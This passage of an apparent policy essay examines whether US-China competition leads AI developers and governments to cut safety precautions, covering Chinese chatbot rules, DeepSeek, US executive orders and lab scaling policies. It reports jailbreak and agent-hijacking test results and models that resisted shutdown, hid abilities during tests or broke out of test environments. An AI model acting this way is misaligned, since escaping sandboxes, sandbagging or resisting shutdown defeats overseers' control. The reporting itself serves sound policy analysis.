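| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None at release |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

A developer that publishes its test results late may still have run the tests on time. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental at release, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. But outsiders could not check the developers' conclusions while people were already using the products.

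Not all the other companies followed xAI's example. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, and OpenAI published one for GPT-5 on the day the model launched that August. The human players in the experiment tended to match an opponent's shortcut, but they had no way to shame the opponent for it.

### China's 2023 rules, step by step

China regulates chatbots under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet, published a draft in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through these steps:

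1. It works out whether the rules apply. The key question is whether it offers the service to the public in mainland China, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Research and a company's internal use are exempt.
2. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. This covers almost any general chatbot. An app that merely uses another company's approved model has a simpler local registration.
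3. The company tests its model. Under a technical document from February 2024, it needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
4. The company submits its results to the CAC's local office, which can test the model itself before the national office reviews the case. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process.
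5. After the launch, the company must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can inspect its training data and algorithms.

The limit on refusals in the third step keeps companies from passing simply by making a chatbot that won't discuss anything.

Zhao points out that the first step has a gap, because a company that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may not be providing a service. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model, and the rules apply only to those who build public services on it.

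### Ernie Bot's wait

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Robin Li showed recorded demonstrations, admitted that the product was not perfect and said there was market demand for it. Only invited users could try it. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. SenseTime and the start-up Zhipu opened their chatbots to the public the same day.

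Chinese companies held back their launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The coordinated opening on 31 August fits that account much better than the idea that several companies happened to finish at the same time. Baidu may also have used the time to improve its model.

Waiting hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt Google, because the same rule applied to all its domestic rivals and its main foreign rival was absent. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese officials had reportedly told big internet platforms not to provide access to it.

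Regulators had nonetheless relaxed their proposal. The April draft would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot's output was true and accurate, and to retrain a misbehaving model within three months. The July version required only effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke recalls that the State Council wanted regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation.

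By then Chinese leaders knew that their companies lagged behind ChatGPT, so American competition may have contributed to the looser rule. But Chinese companies had also complained, correctly, that nobody could guarantee a chatbot's accuracy. Timing is therefore the only evidence that a foreign rival influenced the change, and the stricter rule had never been in force.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

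A long wait for approval does not mean that officials were checking for the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. The first of the 31 risks in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. Under the document, companies should also bear in mind that AI might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these.

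Tests for political content check whether a model will say something forbidden, while tests for dangerous capabilities measure what it can do if someone tries hard to misuse it or if it acts without permission. A chatbot can pass a political test by declining to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still write a computer virus for anyone who phrases the request cleverly.

A regulator who can hold back a chatbot over its politics could also hold one back because it helps people make weapons. So far Chinese officials have mostly used this power for political reasons. Alvin Wang Graylin heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information.

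### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights for anyone to use. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, but did somewhat worse than o1 on difficult science questions. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price per word of output.

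OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1, so the gap in reasoning models was much narrower than many Americans had assumed. Reports of the cost were more misleading, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1 and left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, and that its costs were in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement.

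American investors reacted more strongly, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January, then the largest one-day loss for any company. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and several government bodies, including the navy, told staff not to use DeepSeek's products. Altman praised R1 on 27 January, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

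This is unusually direct testimony that a foreign rival affected an American developer's timetable, but it doesn't identify a precaution that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI released its o3-mini model with a system card on 31 January, about when it had already said it would. It released its deep research tool two days later without a system card. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before the launch, and it published the card three weeks later, when it gave more customers access. Competition from DeepSeek may have caused that delay, but nobody has produced evidence that it led OpenAI to shorten a test.

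Beijing does not seem to have responded by cutting safeguards either. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after R1 China put more effort into spreading AI through its economy, but also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

### How DeepSeek's models did in safety tests

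The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Two of its tests concerned security.

The first was jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model complies despite its training to refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

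The second was agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or web page that the agent reads, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on the American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

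CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The department therefore had a reason to want DeepSeek to do badly. But other testers found similar weaknesses. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got R1 to answer all 50 harmful requests they tried. American models were also vulnerable in their comparisons. An open-weight model from Meta answered 96% of the requests and GPT-4o 86%, while OpenAI's first reasoning model answered only 26%.

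DeepSeek published its own safety results in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. The company judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with an external filter on its answers. It acknowledged that people could jailbreak the model and that users of the open weights might not add such a filter. This fairly candid account broadly agrees with Cisco's comparison, but it appeared eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, when it was too late to withdraw them.

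DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January, had little on safety but included a good example of a safety trade-off. R1 scored about 64% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and DeepSeek said it would have scored over 70% without training to refuse certain requests. DeepSeek accepted the lower score, presumably because Chinese rules required refusals. It had published no policy on testing for dangerous capabilities before R1's release, so it is hard to accuse DeepSeek of abandoning one because of American competition.

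### Chinese developers in 2026

Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, found in its 2026 annual report that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. A developer that published results for one model out of six would count among the five, so developers publish them less consistently than the figure suggests. The report also found that the number of papers Chinese researchers published each month on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

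Some Western companies score as poorly on safety as Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). Mistral came last even though the EU has some of the strictest AI laws, and Anthropic came first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that when the institute graded preparation for the most extreme risks a year earlier, DeepSeek and Zhipu scored zero, but no company scored above a D. Companies in the same country differ so much that nationality alone is a poor guide to how carefully a developer behaves.

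Independent testing in China has further weaknesses. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, evaluated 15 models from three companies and found high risks, but it withheld the names behind most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Buyers can't reward the safer companies without knowing which they are. Paul Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory China's most capable evaluator, but it builds models that compete with those it might test. He found little public evidence that it could demand pre-release access to other developers' models.

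Some Chinese AI developers show signs of change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

Graylin's contacts offered another explanation for weak testing, which does involve a foreign rival. American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips, and several people told him that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. The claim is plausible because tests take computing power. However, the people making it also wanted the controls lifted, and none of them named a test that a company had skipped. Even if they were right, this would differ somewhat from the race dynamics of the 2013 model, in which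 a team cuts precautions to win, because a rival government would be making the precautions harder to take.

### The framework of September 2026

China's latest statement on AI risk covers much more than political content. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, drawn up under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, already mentioned that AI might one day copy itself and seek power.

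TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as already present, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that may outpace human control. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers can't fix every copy. The previous version raised a similar concern, but the Carnegie Endowment found its remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

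The framework still puts development first. Its opening principles call innovation the "first priority" and allow room for error with new technologies under supervision. It lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI's supply chain, alongside faulty chips and stolen data, and it keeps the older concern with ideology. The framework thus treats American rivalry as a danger to China's AI industry, but doesn't cite it as a reason to relax any test.

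Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao notes that it does not give outside evaluators a right to be present during training. Binding rules for agents may follow. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard, according to The Standard.

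### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index of capability and measures how long Chinese models take to match the best score. In January 2026 it reported an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

More recent estimates are at the lower end of that range. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. This is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries, because American companies also publish open-weight models, though the strongest have lately been Chinese. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

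All these figures depend on public tests, which can make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. Developers may train a model on material that resembles the test questions, or on a stronger model's answers, and the model may then do worse on unfamiliar work. CAISI found such a difference in 2025, when the best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's newest, a much wider gap than on general-knowledge questions. American companies also keep some models private for months, so the public record may understate their lead.

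A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leading model can do. The UK institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks about 70% as long as the leader's. If the length doubled every four months, a model with the same lag could complete tasks only half as long.

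A Chinese model can still be dangerous without being the most advanced. In August 2026, researchers at the UK institute said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had got past the barriers of their test environment. OpenAI's agents had done the same in OpenAI's test environment in July.

The size of OpenAI's lead over each rival also helps to identify which one pushed it to shorten testing. If OpenAI had been four months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, it could have given o3's testers another three weeks and kept most of that lead. It had no such margin over Google, whose conference was due to open the day after GPT-4o's launch.

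## Governments that cite the rival when they decide on safety rules

Some government officials openly name a foreign rival when they argue against safety rules, while companies seldom admit that one made them less careful. Since January 2025 senior American officials have argued that the United States shouldn't adopt strict AI rules, let alone a pause, because China might take the lead. The clearest safety requirement they ended made developers report on tests of their most powerful models. Most of the other rules they opposed had never been in force, and California and New York have since passed some anyway. China's leaders speak of keeping AI under human control, but they object to limits that might stop China from catching up.

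### The withdrawal of Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers of models that posed a serious risk to security to report to the government and to red-team the models, which means having testers attack them to find weaknesses. The requirement did not apply to most AI systems. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

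Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) also told agencies to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and it called for laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. With foreign rivals in mind, it directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that might be useful for hacking.

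Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

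The revocation meets the definition of corner-cutting, since the government had thought the reports necessary. But even before it, a developer that reported alarming results could release its model, because Biden had set no standard that models had to pass. Officials lost the information in the reports, though developers could still test their models as freely as before. The leading American companies kept publishing their own results, although several did so late.

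It is less clear that China was the reason. The January order doesn't mention any foreign country. It also gives a second motive, to keep AI free from "ideological bias", and the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 election platform to repeal Biden's order, partly because it objected to its politics. When Trump revoked that order on 20 January, he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders in the same document, most of them unrelated to AI. DeepSeek's R1 can't explain the decision either, since it came out the same day and American investors took a week to react. Rivalry with China may have contributed, but Trump would probably have revoked the order without it.

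### "Winning the Race"

Officials and lobbyists mentioned China more directly as 2025 went on. In May Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". That month the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade association head who called this moratorium important in the race against China, and they also quote advertisements with the same message. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority.

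One lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down. That may be true, but a single federal rule would solve the problem just as effectively as having no rule. State laws also apply, at least in principle, to Chinese companies that do business in the state.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its opening lines describe a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The White House called for less red tape and wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. But it kept some safety work, including evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks and research on how to interpret and control AI systems.

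In December, Trump returned to state AI laws with an order meant to counter them. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law, so the administration threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

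In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance cited China as a reason not to pause AI development. He wondered what would happen if America paused to deal with safety and China carried on, and feared that Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some of the later racing models suggest that this is a good argument against America pausing alone, but not against a pause that both countries could verify.

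Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, stated the safety trade-off most plainly. In January 2026 he ordered the armed forces to put AI into many of their systems and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Teams in the 2013 model reason in much the same way. But an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it, so an army that neglects alignment may also fight worse. Hegseth's statement doesn't cancel any particular test, so its effect depends on officers, who may now find it harder to justify another month of trials.

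| Decision or statement | Safety duty affected | Reference to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Ended developers' reports on red-teaming | "Global AI dominance", in the order that followed |
| Vance on a pause, May 2025 | None, since nobody had imposed a pause | China |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Would have suspended state rules, but failed | China, named by supporters |
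| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No binding duty, but narrower voluntary guidance | A race for dominance |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | None directly | Unnamed adversaries |
| Hegseth on speed, January 2026 | None named, but speed comes before alignment | A military race |

### What Beijing accepts and rejects

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This commits China to very little, because almost everyone agrees that humans should keep control of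 AI, and the remarks leave open what tests a developer should pass and who would check the results.

China has not agreed to slow down. On 14 September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress. Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked for open and inclusive development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He was objecting mainly to Amodei's treatment of China as a threat. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi's words were more cautious, but Trump may have been right that neither government wanted new limits. A freeze would favour the country that is ahead, and Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch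 up (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Some Chinese commentators suspect that Americans who propose limits really want to contain China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. The suspicion has some basis. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. But the suspicion fits a cap on computing power, which might keep China behind, better than it fits a proposal that China warn Washington about a runaway program, which would not reduce China's access to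 chips.

Beijing has its own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put it forward in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its action plan, and China offered the city as a headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal focuses more on coordinating rules and spreading the technology to poorer countries than on testing dangerous models. China's envoy in Geneva, Jia Guide, expressed similar priorities in July 2026, when he told a UN meeting that he hoped all parties would help close the "AI divide". An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more say over the rules, so Washington has reason to be suspicious too.

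China never adopted at least one important safeguard, a general AI law. The State Council had been working on it since mid-2023, according to The Wire China. The draft appeared in the council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening companies that were trying to catch up with America, but the timing alone doesn't show that this was the reason.

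China kept its narrower rules in force after Trump revoked Biden's order, and in September 2025 it added a requirement to label AI-generated content. These decisions show little sign of race dynamics between the two governments.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help bring one about. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the evidence for a determined Chinese race to superintelligence was weak. Arbel and Tokson apply a similar argument to law and policy. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each government sees the other's spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spends more in response, even if both only want to protect themselves.

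Arbel and Tokson also argue that hurrying can help the rival. A new model shows competitors what is possible, and they can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of similar campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. If copying is this easy, when an American company releases a model a month sooner, the Chinese version may arrive sooner too.

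Other writers accept that the two countries compete but argue that there is more than one race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including one to use AI in the economy and another to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. The leader may differ from race to race. In April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. OpenRouter's users are only part of the market, and many of them probably choose Chinese models for their low price.

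Critics have also looked at who benefits from talk of an AI race. Transformer describes how the technology industry used it to seek export controls and military partnerships as well as lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute finds the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy. But people who benefit from an argument can still be right, so it should be judged on its merits.

The most important disagreement is about whether a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win a military AI race for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. They admit that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a growing advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. A government that doubts this forecast has a stronger reason to race. Even a temporary lead can help a country that holds it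 at a critical moment, such as the start of a war.

### The case against letting China lead

A Chinese lead could well be dangerous. A one-party state with the world's best AI could watch and censor its people more thoroughly and might be more willing to use force against Taiwan. Countries that relied on its models would also depend on a government that already controls what chatbots may say about politics. Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that America will fall behind everywhere if it does so on AI.

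Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower reason in November 2026, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He said that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because they provide the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. He was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack comes from those models, since agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But his point about defence doesn't depend on that claim, because a country needs good defences whoever the attacker is.

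A lead can also let a country take more precautions without falling behind, as in the 2013 model. If the United States would use a lead to test carefully and China would not, an American lead would make both countries safer. But that benefit disappears if the United States skips the tests to stay ahead.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of the lead a rule would use up. Recent estimates put American models roughly four to seven months ahead, so a six-month pause by America alone could use up nearly all of that. Sending the government the results of tests that a developer has already run takes somebody a few days. The fear of a Chinese lead is a serious objection to a one-sided pause but a poor one to Biden's reporting duty. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the mistake the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will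 bring security through dominance.

Fear of China doesn't make politicians oppose every rule, either. Schumer was among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium.

### Safeguards that returned in a weaker form

In June 2026 Trump partly reversed his decision of the year before by signing Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. Officials are to develop a classified process for measuring how good the models are at hacking, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Participation is voluntary, and developers need no licence or clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

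CIO Dive calls the order a "striking about-face" and attributes it to the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Trump was still talking about the race with China, but an American company had now built a model that frightened American officials. Their fear seems to have outweighed the wish to avoid regulating American companies.

Access to a model may be more useful than a report because officials can run their own tests, but a company can now refuse access. An earlier proposal allowed a review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered too long. Ninety days is a large part of a four-month lead. The review would also have delayed each company's sales, so the executives had a reason to object even without Chinese competition. Developers could have kept working on their next model during the review, so it would have set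 them back by less than 90 days.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". By signing, the companies took on some extra work that their Chinese rivals did not have to do. Either they thought the work would hardly slow them down, or foreign competition mattered less to them than their lobbyists had claimed. Signing was also easier because their main domestic rivals were signing too.

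Two states have gone further and made some precautions compulsory. In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, California passed a law under which the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, days after Trump's order against state laws. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The argument about China didn't prevent either law. It may have weakened them, but companies that disliked the cost may have done so too.

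### The dialogue and the incident channel

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent announced afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

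Trump and Xi agreed later that week to set up a channel for such incidents. The White House announced that both leaders would also use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account used only the term "AI", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows, but it described the dialogue and the channel in similar terms.

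UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that American and Chinese military officials held the first meeting of a group on crisis communication in early November. Bessent then said that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could reduce each side's fear that the other is skipping tests, but only if each believes what the other tells it.

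The day after the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to decide which actions count as major, and whether a person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds counts as being in control.

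Bessent's insistence that keeping a human involved had nothing to do with competition is hard to accept. If a human decision takes time, each army will want the other to wait for one. Hegseth said in 2026 that "speed wins", and some Chinese strategists thought similarly by 2017. In September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, partly to preserve human judgement in war, had not passed by the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

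At a press conference, Trump described the result of the summit as "joint guardrails" and also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He later said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

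The two governments could probably agree to the incident channel because it does not require either side to slow down. It is meant to keep them from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the attack was intended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the channel will reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

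Hotlines between the United States and China have often failed when they were most needed. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing suspended a military hotline in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

The governments must also learn of an incident before they can report it to each other. Paul Triolo told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. California already requires such reports, but they go to the state government. The US government may therefore need a national version of the kind of rule it has tried to stop states from making if its channel with China is to work.

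## Laboratories' safety pledges and pauses under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing how competitors' behaviour could change their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival built a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop work whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because its rivals might carry on. Both documents connect precautions to rivals' behaviour, so they are unusually good evidence that competition affects decisions about safety. But later in 2026 both companies also held back training or releases even though this put them at some disadvantage, contrary to what one would expect from the racing argument.

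### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

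The clause on competitors applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area on three conditions:

1. It judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
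3. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get a similar model that has none.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, quoting the summary in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements". The full conditions are stricter than that phrase suggests. OpenAI has to remain more careful than the rival it is responding to, whereas players in the racing experiment could match an opponent's shortcut exactly. But the least careful rival then sets the minimum, and if that rival has published an open-weight model with no safeguards, being "more protective" requires very little. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the first condition holds. The second condition is the most useful to outsiders because it should at least let them find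 out if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

The new framework also drops OpenAI's tests for persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o scored "medium" in 2024. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that rules on how people use its products would deal with it better. OpenAI may have had competitors in mind, but it didn't give that as a reason.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

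Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version, from 2023, required Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

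The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it said had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

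An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises and how those promises depend on its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
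| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument for theirs | It will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the 2013 model. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, but it does promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

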